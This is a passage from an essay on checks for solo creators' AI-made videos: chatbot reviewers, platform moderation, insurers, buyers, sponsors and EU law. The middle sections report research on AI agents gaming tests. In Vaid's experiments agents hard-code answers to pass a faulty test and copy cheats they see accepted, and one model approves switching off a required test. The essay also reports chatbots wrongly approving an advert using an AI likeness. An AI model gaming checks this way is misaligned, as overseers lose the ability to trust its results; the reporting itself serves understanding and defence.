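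The results were worse when Ren left out the policy and asked the chatbots to write an advertising brief, with the licence record attached for reference. They wrote it in 12 of 75 cases where the record showed no valid permission. ChatGPT wrote nine of the 12 and added a warning about the licence each time, but the company would still have had a finished brief.

Ren then added a record of the picture's origin, much like the ones that generators attach. Here is how often the five chatbots approved a skincare advertisement when no licence existed and the policy was in place:

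| What the chatbots knew about the picture | Real photograph | AI-made portrait of Ren |
|---|---|---|
| No record of its origin | 0 of 15 | 0 of 14 |
| A record of its origin | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| The same record, naming the company as the file's copyright holder | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

In all 13 mistaken approvals, the chatbot reasoned that an AI-made picture showed no real person and so needed no permission, but the portrait was a recognisable likeness of Ren. A clearance lawyer would have pointed out that copyright in a file and permission to use a face are separate rights. The mark, which is meant to protect viewers, made the reviewers more lenient towards the advertiser.

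No chatbot approved the advertisement when the record showed that Ren had refused, wherever the picture came from. The study used one face, few pictures and three runs of each combination, so it shows that the mistake happens but not how common it is. Ren has an interest in a commercial project that licenses artists' likenesses, though the approvals were counted mechanically from one line of each answer.

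### Several models, one mistake

Four of the five chatbots wrongly approved the AI-made portrait in at least one of the three runs that named the company as copyright holder, and they gave the same reason. ChatGPT approved it in all three runs, Gemini and Kimi in two each, and Qwen in one. At those rates, a creator who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi and followed the majority would have got a wrong approval about 89% of the time. Three runs are far too few to estimate this figure precisely, but they show that a majority vote helps little when reviewers share a false premise.

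Shared failures like this seem to be common among language models. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one standard set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made the same errors especially often, even when different companies had built them.

A model's check of its own draft is even weaker evidence. If it wrote that sewage causes a particular illness because it was trained on bad sources, it will draw on the same training when asked whether the sentence is true. In the same conversation, it also has access to the reasoning that led to the draft, like a nurse who hears the first nurse's answer before checking the dose.

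Models may also favour their own writing. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 2, could recognise their own writing better than chance, and that models trained to recognise it better also favoured it more when scoring summaries. If a creator asks a chatbot to choose between its own script and a freelancer's, it may therefore favour its own.

A reviewer of the same type can still be accurate if it has a clear rule and can see the evidence. In one of Sumer Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer examined cheating by other copies of the same model and approved only one of 172 cheats, though what happened after the rejections was less reassuring.

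### Agents that copy a rejected cheat

A solo creator might run several AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. One might collect facts, another write the script and another review it, all working from a shared folder. Vaid's (2026) *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* is relevant to this setup because it reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how cheating passes between agents.

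Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

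In the experiment with the AI reviewer, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, although nearly every cheat was labeled as rejected. This was far below the rate for accepted cheats but well above the rate for agents working alone. Vaid's first explanation is that agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. The second is that the record shows agents a method, since the cheat was the only code in sight that passed.

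A writing agent could similarly invent a quotation if the creator demands a powerful one and the interviews contain none. If the reviewer struck out the invented quotation but left it in the folder, it would show the next agent how to meet the demand. Nobody has tested this. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, and in most of them the researcher had planted the first cheat.

Warnings worked if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team's chat about a cheat before anyone had accepted it, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after acceptance. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and two after a second. So the reviewer should probably see a script before the creator marks it as approved, and someone should remove what the reviewer rejects, though Vaid leaves testing removal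 to future work.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. Handing the problem to a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes also helped, lowering the rate to 39%. A creator could apply this by opening a new conversation for each script.

The choice of model made a large difference, but no company's model seems to be the safest reviewer for every job. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these tests and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. However, it approved switching off a required test in a substantial share of Wu and colleagues' runs, and Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

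### Who hires the AI reviewer?

The person under review controls even a very accurate AI reviewer. She chooses it and can switch to another if she dislikes its answer. She also words its instructions, which made a large difference in Ren's study. The chatbots never accepted a claim that someone had agreed verbally when the instructions stated a policy, but they wrote the brief in five of 15 such cases when there was none. The user could also leave out the most effective ban in Köbis and colleagues' dice experiments.

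The creator also controls the evidence. Ren typed the licence records into the prompt, and the chatbots approved the 60 valid requests with no way to check whether the licences existed. That was sensible for the study, but in real use a creator without a licence could type "Status: GRANTED" and get an approval to keep in her files.

Someone producing alone with AI chooses the AI reviewer, can rewrite the question before it answers, and can ignore the answer even if several other AI reviewers agree with it. A Channel 4 lawyer works for the channel whose programmes he reviews, but the producer didn't choose him and can't rewrite the question before he answers it.

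### Making an AI reviewer more independent

A solo creator can limit her own power over the reviewer, though she can always undo the limits. The easiest change is to have one company's model write the draft and another company's model review it. In Ren's study, Claude was the only chatbot that never accepted the AI-made portrait, so adding it would have exposed the mistake if the creator had given its one objection more weight than four approvals. Claude also twice asked for more verification when the licence was valid, a minor drawback. But the creator couldn't have known beforehand which model would disagree with the others.

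Fixed criteria have the best evidence. The same chatbots that wrote unauthorised briefs for 12 of 75 requests made no mistakes on the matching requests when they had a written policy to apply. Rewording the policy test in a conversational style changed the usual answer in only three of 30 comparisons, and never to an approval. But the criteria need to cover the likely misunderstanding. Ren recommends stating that the rule applies to any picture of an identifiable person, including an AI-made one, and asking whose face it is before asking where the file came from. Ren has not tested this wording.

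She could write such a policy once, before she has a script she loves, and use it unchanged for every video. A saved log would show whether she had altered it. The log should include every answer in full, because answers vary and she could otherwise keep whichever one suited her. Qwen sometimes gave Ren two responses to a single prompt, and in two cases one response was to block the request and the other was to ask for verification. No experiment seems to have tested whether keeping logs makes solo creators more careful.

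A rule about when to consult a human should depend on the script's subject, not on whether the AI reviewer asks for help. In 120 of Ren's runs, the right answer was to request proof of permission, but the five chatbots did so in only 53. ChatGPT asked in 23 of its 24 runs, while Gemini, Qwen and Kimi mostly just refused. A refusal prevents the misuse, but it doesn't tell the creator whom to ask, and she may take the request to another tool. A fixed rule could send every accusation against a named person or company to a lawyer, and every film involving a child to someone outside the project.

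She can also test the reviewer by planting errors she knows about. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and the hospital simulations did something similar with expired drugs and mismatched wristbands. The creator could plant ten false claims in an old script and count how many the reviewer finds. If it missed three, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. With 50 planted errors and 15 misses, the range narrows to roughly 18% to 45%. The test would cover only the kinds of error she thought to plant.

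## Checks made by platforms

A solo creator can ignore an AI reviewer's objections but not the platform's, because the platform can limit her video's audience, stop it earning money or delete it. YouTube receives more than 500 hours of video every minute, according to *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft about its copyright system. Watching it all once would take about 90,000 people working eight hours a day, so software does most of the first checks. YouTube says the software acts alone only when it is highly confident of a violation, and otherwise passes suspicious videos to a trained person.

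Suppose the creator uploads her lake video with generated shots of brown water, generated music and a script that says Northmere Water's sewage made fourteen-year-old Ella ill. During the upload, YouTube screens the video for copyright claims and for material that might put off advertisers. YouTube recommends waiting for the results but lets creators make a video public while the checks are running (*Uploading videos to monetize with ads*).

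YouTube has also tested an early check for some violations of its Community Guidelines, which cover matters such as violence, scams and child safety. Social Media Today reported that a creator whose video triggers a warning can change it or publish it anyway, but may get a penalty if YouTube later confirms the violation. None of these checks covers whether the sewage made Ella ill.

### Warnings that people can dismiss

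Twitter, now called X, tested whether such warnings change what people post. In a randomised experiment, its software looked for offensive language in drafts and asked the writers to reconsider. Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico reported in 2022 that users who got these prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. Prompted users cancelled about 9% of the tweets that triggered a prompt and revised another 22%, though many of the revised tweets were no less offensive. They also wrote fewer offensive tweets afterwards.

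In 2021 TikTok tested a prompt on videos whose claims its fact-checkers could not confirm. Anyone who tried to share one saw a reminder that the content was unverified and had to choose whether to go ahead. Shares fell by 24% and likes by 7%.

Smaller experiments have asked people about truth. In Lisa Fazio's 2020 study of 501 people, those who had to explain why a headline was true or false became less willing to share false headlines. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked some of 856 Americans to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline before deciding which COVID-19 headlines they would share. This nearly tripled the gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,583 people and found a much smaller effect. Pennycook's team also sent a similar question to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart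 or Infowars. Over the next day, these users shared links from somewhat more reliable sources.

Most of these people were replying to somebody or passing on a headline, which takes seconds. The lake creator has worked on her video for days and likes her line about the sewage, so a prompt would probably affect her less. A prompt would not affect John, the YouTuber who invented murders, because he already knew his stories were false. Nobody seems to have tested prompts on people uploading their own AI-made videos. A prompt that asked for a source for each accusation would be closer to what network advertising editors did, but those editors also read the evidence.

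### Matching music and faces

YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, compares uploads with a database of recordings supplied by rights holders. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience or gives its advertising revenue to the rights holder, depending on what the rights holder chose in advance. The generated music in the lake video will probably match nothing. If the creator had used a commercial song, the system might have caught it, but she would have needed to produce a licence only if she disputed the claim.

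According to YouTube figures given by Arnórsson and colleagues, the platform issued roughly 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, and uploaders disputed 0.51% of them. Uploaders won 67% of those disputes (about 8.5 million), usually because the rights holder dropped the claim or didn't reply within 30 days. The undisputed claims may have been correct, or the uploaders may have thought a dispute wasn't worth the trouble.

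On YouTube, the company that made a Content ID claim also rules on the first dispute. If the uploader appeals, the rights holder has seven days to respond and can keep the claim in place only by filing a formal removal request. That request can put a strike, or formal penalty, on the uploader's channel, which might frighten a small creator into accepting a false claim. If she accepted, she would usually lose only the video's advertising revenue, because rights holders chose to take that money for over 90% of claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

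To test Content ID, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded a variety of recordings and compositions. The system was generally good at recognising the music but worse at establishing who held the rights. Nearly half of the uploads that should have passed got a claim, often because the rights information was incomplete or unverified. For example, YouTube doesn't require rights holders to enter the date a copyright expires. The researchers chose the music, so this rate may not apply to ordinary videos. The system also flagged about 90% of works represented by major labels but only about half of the others, so independent musicians get less protection.

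YouTube scans new uploads for AI versions of a person's face only if that person is an adult and enrols by submitting a government ID and a short video of her face. She can then request the removal of any she objects to. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced a similar search for singers' voices on 4 December. Ella is too young to enrol, so she or a parent would have to find the video and file a privacy complaint. The face scan would not have flagged the doctors in Medvi's advertisements, because they don't seem to exist.

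YouTube can refuse a removal request because it allows parody and satire, and people who used its deepfake detection tool in the first year asked for relatively few removals, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). A successful claim can block a video completely. In August 2026 YouTube announced four grounds on which an uploader can dispute a claim: documented consent, parody or public interest, footage made without AI, and a mistake about who appears in the video. Rijo (2026) points out in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that the company did not say how long a review would take or how many disputes succeed. YouTube asks about consent only after someone complains, which is later than a producer, who collects a signed release before anybody sees the film.

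### Labels for viewers

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose realistic AI material that shows a real person doing something they didn't do, alters footage of a real place or event, or depicts a scene that never happened. They must also disclose AI-made music that is the main focus of a video. The generated brown water therefore needs a label. The script doesn't, even if a chatbot wrote all of it and invented the cause of Ella's illness, because YouTube classes scriptwriting as production assistance, along with thumbnails and titles.

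Since May 2026, YouTube has automatically added labels when its software detects significant photorealistic AI use and the creator hasn't said whether she used any. If she thinks the label is wrong, she can usually remove it by updating her disclosure. She can't remove it if she made the material with YouTube's own AI tools, if the file's metadata identifies it as fully AI-made, or if YouTube applied the label after a manual review. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose can lose videos or their share of advertising revenue.

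A label alone doesn't affect a video's recommendations or earnings, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). That removes one motive for hiding AI use, though it may not be the main one. John stopped labelling his videos because he thought the labels drove viewers away.

### Advertising money and reach

To earn advertising money, a creator must join the YouTube Partner Program, which requires a minimum audience. Members rate their own videos against YouTube's rules on what advertisers will accept. If a creator's past ratings have been accurate, YouTube relies on her rating at first and lets the video earn money immediately. Otherwise it relies more on its software and holds back advertisements until the checks finish. This is a sensible compensating control because it directs more checking at people without a good record. A creator who disagrees with a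 restriction can ask for a person to review it. However, the rules mainly keep advertisements away from unsuitable material, so a calm video with a false accusation might well pass.

YouTube no longer gives fully AI-made songs a share of subscription payments, though they can still earn advertising money, according to Constantin (2026) in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*. YouTube also says it is recommending low-quality AI music less often. Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, told the Financial Times that cheap AI tracks were taking money from human artists, but that the financial effect so far was not significant.

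Deezer, a music streaming service based in Paris, was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, and on peak days they made up more than half of all uploads. In April it was receiving nearly 75,000 a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. If each track lasted three minutes, listening to one day's AI-generated tracks in October would take 4,500 hours, or an eight-hour day for more than 560 people.

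Deezer uses software to detect AI-made tracks rather than trying to approve each track. It labels the ones it detects and keeps them out of recommendations, though listeners can still find and play them. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer has excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations and plans to let users hide AI music from their searches too before the end of 2026. Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent.

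The low share of streams may be due as much to listeners' lack of interest as to Deezer's policy. The detector can also miss tracks because it recognises only certain generators, a limit that Deezer's researchers acknowledged in a report, according to Michigan Public (2025). It identifies songs made with AI, not songs with something wrong in them, so the policy removes recommendations from an honest musician who generates a whole song but not from a human singer who defames his neighbour. Still, limiting reach is a better answer to 90,000 tracks a day than a queue for approval, because a musician flagged by mistake loses some listeners but can still release her music.

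### Complaints, removals and appeals

Once the lake video is public, any viewer can report it. A first violation of the Community Guidelines usually brings only a warning, which expires after 90 days if the creator takes a short training course. YouTube closes a channel after three strikes within 90 days and can close one immediately for severe abuse. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Community Guidelines strike or video removal*, she has six months to appeal a warning or strike and a year to appeal a removal. She can appeal each strike only once.

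YouTube promises that a person will review every appeal against such a decision. Some creators doubt this, and Rijo mentions reports from November 2025 that rejections arrived within minutes.

People who appear in a video can also file a privacy complaint. Before deciding on the complaint, YouTube lets the creator trim the video or blur part of it. Northmere Water could complain of defamation instead, but whoever handled the complaint wouldn't have the laboratory's report unless somebody sent it.

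### How this differs from a standards department

NBC's advertising staff screened about 50,000 items a year, while YouTube receives 50,000 hours of video in about 100 minutes. YouTube is also faster, finding most discrepancies in creators' ratings within an hour, whereas a network drama took weeks to go from script to finished tape.

The network's reviewers knew much more about each work, though, because they followed it through rehearsals and could ask the producer where a line came from, while YouTube gets only a finished file. An NBC reviewer could tell a producer how to fix a scene, but a YouTube creator usually gets a notice naming the policy she broke.

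A person injured by a broadcast could also sue the network, and the network's stations could lose their licences. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from being sued as the publisher of what their users post, so Northmere would have to sue the creator. YouTube therefore risks less than Channel 4 if its reviewers miss the line about sewage. The protection also lets YouTube carry millions of people whom no network would have put on the air.

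Advertisers pay for both the networks and YouTube. YouTube keeps 45% of the advertising revenue from ordinary videos, so it earns more when a misleading video is popular. The networks had a similar conflict, but they put people in charge of refusing advertisements and accepted some lost sales. The best evidence of how a large platform handles this conflict comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

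### What Meta earned from suspected scams

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated in one document that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, and in another that it earned about $7 billion a year from such advertisements. It banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them, but this also brought in more money from those who paid.

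Reuters also reported that in the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. If so, the cap limited how much fraud the reviewers could stop, no matter how much they found.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a "selective view" of the company's work against fraud. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

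His objection to the 10% is reasonable, since software that flags suspects will also flag some innocent people. But it doesn't explain why Meta kept selling advertisements to people it thought were probably crooks. Cost is only a partial excuse. At $7 billion a year for 15 billion showings a day, an advertisement shown 10,000 times earned Meta about $13. That would pay a reviewer up to $65 an hour for 12 minutes' work, the time a network editor spent on each item. Review would take much of the profit from small campaigns, but Meta could afford it for the widely seen ones, which do the most harm.

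### What the law requires platforms to remove

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026* (2026) notes that the Act's removal duties have been in force since 19 May 2026. Platforms that mainly carry users' material must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. Platforms don't have to hear from the uploader, and the Act protects them if they remove a lawful image in good faith.

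The European Union's Digital Services Act applies to anything illegal under EU law or the law of a member country, which can include defamation. Anyone can report content, and the platform must decide on the report promptly and carefully, though the Act sets no general deadline in hours. A platform that learns of illegal content and does nothing can lose its protection from liability.

The Act also gives the creator more rights than American law does. If a platform removes her video, recommends it less or stops paying her because it considers the video illegal or against its rules, it must tell her why. All but the smallest platforms must give her at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can't use software alone to decide her complaint. She can then go to an independent dispute body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users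 in the EU must also assess and reduce the serious risks their services create. Fines can reach 6% of a platform's worldwide annual turnover.

Neither law requires a platform to approve the lake video before publication. The European law forbids governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post.

### The case against stronger gates

A platform could hold every upload until somebody approved it, as the networks did with scripts. Critics can point to mistakes platforms already make. In October 2026 YouTube removed the musician Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song, which is too old for anyone to own. Media Nov Records, a company that fills YouTube with AI-made loop videos, had claimed it with an automated tool. YouTube put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an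 email from the news site 404 Media, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), but most people in her position don't have a reporter to help them.

YouTube judged that more than 6% of the requests sent through its copyright removal form in 2025 were probably false assertions of ownership, according to a TorrentFreak article reproduced on chat.macaw.me. Stricter platform checks would give people who file false claims more power, unless they were penalised for it. The Digital Services Act partly provides for such penalties by requiring platforms to suspend people who often send obviously unfounded notices. Civil-liberties groups have criticised the Take It Down Act for lacking a similar safeguard, and its 48-hour deadline does encourage platforms to remove material before checking the claim. But a fake nude picture can do lasting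 damage in two days, which the person in it can't undo by winning a dispute later.

Checks before publication also burden small creators more than large ones. A studio has staff to answer a likeness claim with a signed release, while a solo creator may have only a friend's permission in a text message. If YouTube asked everyone for clearance papers before publication, many harmless videos would never appear. The usual proposal is to ask for papers only when the risk is high, such as for a film about an identifiable child. This is sound, but it depends on the software recognising a risky film.

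The objection about power is harder to answer, because a few platforms now have much the same control over what most people see as the three American networks once had. American courts generally treat a platform's refusal to carry material as protected speech, so a creator can rarely force it to publish her work. Courts may treat recommendation differently. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose declined to block a Californian law that restricts personalised feeds for children. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who thinks the ruling is badly wrong, summed it up as protecting the right to block speech but not the right to recommend it. If other courts agree, governments could find it easier to regulate how platforms spread videos than whether they carry them. That could limit the platforms' power, but it would also give politicians more influence over what people see.

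I think these objections rule out approval of every video, but they are much weaker against checks on paid advertisements. An advertiser pays the platform for an audience, and the platform can check who is paying without deciding what is true. Reuters reported in December 2025 that scam advertisements fell steeply in Taiwan after the law there made Meta verify its advertisers. Meta had considered verifying them everywhere, but its documents showed that this would be expensive and would lose sales, and it mostly did so where governments insisted. Meta replied that verification is not a complete solution and works best alongside its other tools.

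## Insurers, buyers and the law as outside reviewers

YouTube loses little if one of its creators libels a water company, but an insurer that covers the video may have to pay, and a distributor that bought it could be sued. Insurers and distributors therefore ask questions before a work is released and can turn it down if they dislike the answers. A solo creator usually deals with them only if she wants to sell her work.

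### Insuring the lake film

Suppose a distributor offers to buy a longer version of the lake video if the creator has errors and omissions insurance. According to Beer, Levy and Rosini, lawyers who advise documentary makers, a typical contract requires cover of at least $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, for three years. The deductible, the amount she pays on a claim before the insurer pays anything, can be at most $25,000. Such a policy costs at least $2,500.

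She applies through a specialist broker, using a form such as *Multimedia Production E&O Application* (2011), which is for productions with budgets of up to $5 million. She ticks boxes such as "Innocuous" or "Investigative Reporting" to describe the film and states whether it shows any identifiable living person. She also reports whether she screened it for defamation, breach of privacy and copyright infringement, and whether a qualified lawyer did or supervised the screening.

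The form comes with a list of clearance steps. Somebody must read the script for defamatory or intrusive material before production starts, trace where the story came from and check whether anyone else has used the title. The producer needs a written release from every recognisable person, legally binding consent for a child such as Ella, and licences for the music.

As Beer and colleagues explain, the producer has to name a lawyer, and both must read the insurer's clearance steps and agree to follow them. The lawyer typically monitors the production and reviews the film during editing. The lawyer also writes a letter giving an opinion that the title and any unlicensed material are defensible. The insurer's own lawyer then reads the documents, and cover usually takes a week or two to arrange.

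In effect, the insurer makes the creator hire the reviewer she would otherwise have skipped. It also gives her a reason to be truthful, because she can lie to a chatbot about having a licence without penalty, but an insurer that discovers a false answer can cancel the policy. Even careless mistakes can lead an insurer to refuse a claim, according to Doc Society's *Your Safer Film Guide*. Still, the insurer knows mainly what she and her lawyer tell it, just as the BBC knew mainly what Hoyo Films told it.

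Without insurance, a solo filmmaker probably can't sell her film. Distributors don't want to pay for its mistakes, so most of their contracts require the filmmaker to deliver proof of insurance, according to SNR Films. She would also have to pay for her own defence if sued, which can be ruinous even if she wins. Tokio Marine HCC's *From script to screen* (2025) describes a documentary producer who used a photographer's pictures without permission. The law allowed the use, but defending it cost more than $75,000. With a $25,000 deductible, an insurer would have paid about two-thirds of that.

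If she waits until the film is finished to seek insurance, Northmere Water may already have complained. Insurers will then probably exclude any later claim by Northmere, which is the claim she most needs covered.

Insurers look for people who might sue rather than for falsehoods. Tokio Marine HCC considers documentaries that suggest wrongdoing by real people or companies the riskiest kind, so the lake film would get close attention even if every word were true. An exaggerated claim about a vitamin might get none, because it harms nobody's reputation. Policies are meant for honest mistakes and typically exclude dishonesty, deceptive trade practices and consumer fraud, so John, who invented murders, would have got little from one.

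### How insurers treat AI-made work

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. It removes cover for any loss "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI, as quoted in Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion applies to content that a policyholder creates or distributes with AI, and to the policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

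A policy with this clause would be nearly worthless to a solo creator. It wouldn't cover her script, pictures or narration, or a generated clip of dead fish that a stranger sent her and she believed was real.

In 2026, ISO, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, the basic cover that many small businesses buy. Two of them remove cover for "personal and advertising injury", which usually includes libel.

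It is too early to know how many insurers will use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects some version to appear quickly in most kinds of policy, but that competition may lead some insurers to charge more instead of excluding AI. For now, older policies may cover AI because nobody thought to exclude it.

Film insurance is a small market, so a few insurers' decisions could determine the outcome for solo creators. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that about ten insurers cover film and television, and that only two or three cover some specialised kinds of production. If most of them adopted Berkley's clause, a solo creator would be in much the same position as a producer whom all three American networks had turned down. Marc Idelson, who runs an agency that insures productions, said of AI filmmaking, "I don't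 think we really understand the exposures yet."

Some insurers may instead make review a condition of cover. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, summarise a report by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Insurers designed errors and omissions policies for human error, so an underwriter may agree to cover a person's failure to notice a chatbot's mistake, but not a fault in the policyholder's own software. Underwriters have begun sending firms questionnaires about their rules for using AI, their staff training and the points at which a person checks the output. Firms with good answers are likely to pay less for cover.

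If an insurer asks whether a person checks everything, a solo creator can truthfully say yes if she does it herself. But her software could repeat one mistake in forty videos, and it may be hard to decide whether that counts as one claim or forty. If it counts as forty, she has to pay a deductible on each, so the insurer might pay nothing.

Insurers aren't neutral judges of how much insurance people need. In *AI, media and liability*, Urosevic interviewed Alexander Blair-Johns, the head of an underwriting firm, who advises influencers and podcasters to buy specialist media cover because general policies leave gaps over privacy and the use of a person's identity. He is probably right about the gaps, but he also has a financial interest in people buying insurance.

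### What buyers want filmmakers to prove

Distributors used to ask mainly who owned a film and everything in it, but now they may also ask how it was made. gen-ai.news' *You Don't Have to Use AI in Your Film* (2026) summarises an article by a producer who says that insurers are starting to ask whether AI was used in the footage, music or script. Filmmakers who used no AI themselves need records too, because an editor may have patched a background with a generative tool without telling anyone, or a temporary AI voice may have stayed in the final version. The producer sells software for keeping such records, but the problem is real for any film made by freelancers who have since moved on. Keeping records is easier for a solo creator, who can log everything herself.

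The Mise En Scène Company's *Human Provenance in Film* offers a simpler method, which was due to start at the Cannes film festival in 2026. The producer signs one form classing the film as "No AI Used", "Assistive AI" or "Generative AI", and the form goes with the film to each new buyer. Buyers can use it to decide what to ask about, but not to judge whether the film is accurate, and only the producer vouches for the classification.

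Buyers also worry about whether the filmmaker owns what she is selling. In the United States, a picture or clip that AI made from a text prompt alone has no copyright, though a filmmaker can own her script and her arrangement of the clips, according to Indie Shorts Mag's *Who Owns an AI-Generated Film?* (2026). Scott Mann, whose company Flawless makes AI tools for film, said in Luminate's *Why Gen AI in Content Production Poses Legal Risks to Studios* that studios can't sell generated material without a clear record of all the licences behind it.

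Lawyers writing for the International Documentary Association generally advise clients to use models trained on licensed material, such as those that Adobe and Getty offer. Many companies that offer such models promise to cover a user's legal costs if a copyright holder sues over the output, but that promise wouldn't help with a libel suit.

### Selling to Netflix

Netflix has published rules on generative AI for the companies that make its programmes. A producer needs the least clearance when five conditions are met: the output doesn't copy protected work; the tools don't keep production material or train on it; the producer uses them in a secure business system where possible; the generated material is temporary and won't appear in the finished programme; and it doesn't replace a performer or union work without consent.

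A producer who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of these must "escalate to your Netflix contact" before going ahead, according to the guidance quoted by Willison (2025). TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* reports that some uses always need written approval. According to the trade magazine Broadcast, producers need approval to generate main characters or settings central to the story, and documented consent to imitate a real performer.

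A solo creator who offered Netflix the lake film would fail the fourth condition, because her generated footage is the finished film. She would also have to explain the brown water, since Netflix, according to Cineuropa, warns against misleading material that blurs fact and fiction, such as fabricated news footage. Someone at Netflix who didn't make the film would then decide.

These rules are most useful when a producer is unsure. Channel 4 expects its producers to recognise a legal problem and ask about it, whereas Netflix producers only have to notice that they don't know the answer. A solo creator can check her own work against the five conditions, but without a buyer she has no one to ask when she is unsure.

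Netflix's rules depend on producers reporting their own use of AI, as King Features' ban did before the summer reading list. Mark Lezama, a copyright lawyer, said in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review* that the rules will work only as well as the partners comply. Unlike King Features' freelancers, a Netflix producer who discloses AI use can get permission for it.

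### How sponsors vet creators

Many solo creators will never sell a film, but quite a few have sponsors. Net Influencer asked 28 people at agencies, talent managers and technology firms how they review creators' work. Most described a similar routine. The sponsor or its agency writes a detailed brief, and the creator submits a draft. Software checks the draft for missing advertising disclosures, competitors' names and banned phrases, and a person gives final approval. One firm gives every channel a safety grade from A to F so that sponsors can avoid hiring risky creators.

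Sponsor review is a real check before release, because a sponsor can refuse a draft and some contracts require the creator to film it again. But the check is harder to do well when there are many videos. One agency had to review 1,250 videos in three days, about 52 per working hour. At another, people check every short video in full, but in long ones they check only the passages about the sponsor's product and leave most of the rest to software. One respondent said the lawyers usually see the work too late to change anything.

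A sponsor reviews a video to protect its own brand. If a water filter company sponsored the lake video, its agency would check that the creator said "sponsored" and pronounced the product's name correctly. Software might flag the accusation against Northmere as controversial, but the agency would have little reason to ask for the laboratory report. The company might even like the line about sewage, since it could help sell filters.

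### Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act now gives some creators a reason to have their work reviewed, even if they never deal with a buyer. Under Article 50(4), anyone who professionally uses AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI did so. Pinsent Masons quotes an exception for text that "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and for which a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility for the publication of the content".

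The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI tools already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, but publishers got no extension, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The rule applies to professional creators. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count anyone who regularly earns money from her work as a professional, but not someone who posts for fun. Under the guidelines, the rule can also cover creators outside Europe if they knowingly publish to people there. Matters of public interest include public health and the environment, so a written version of the lake script would need a disclosure unless the exception applied. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what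 the Act means.

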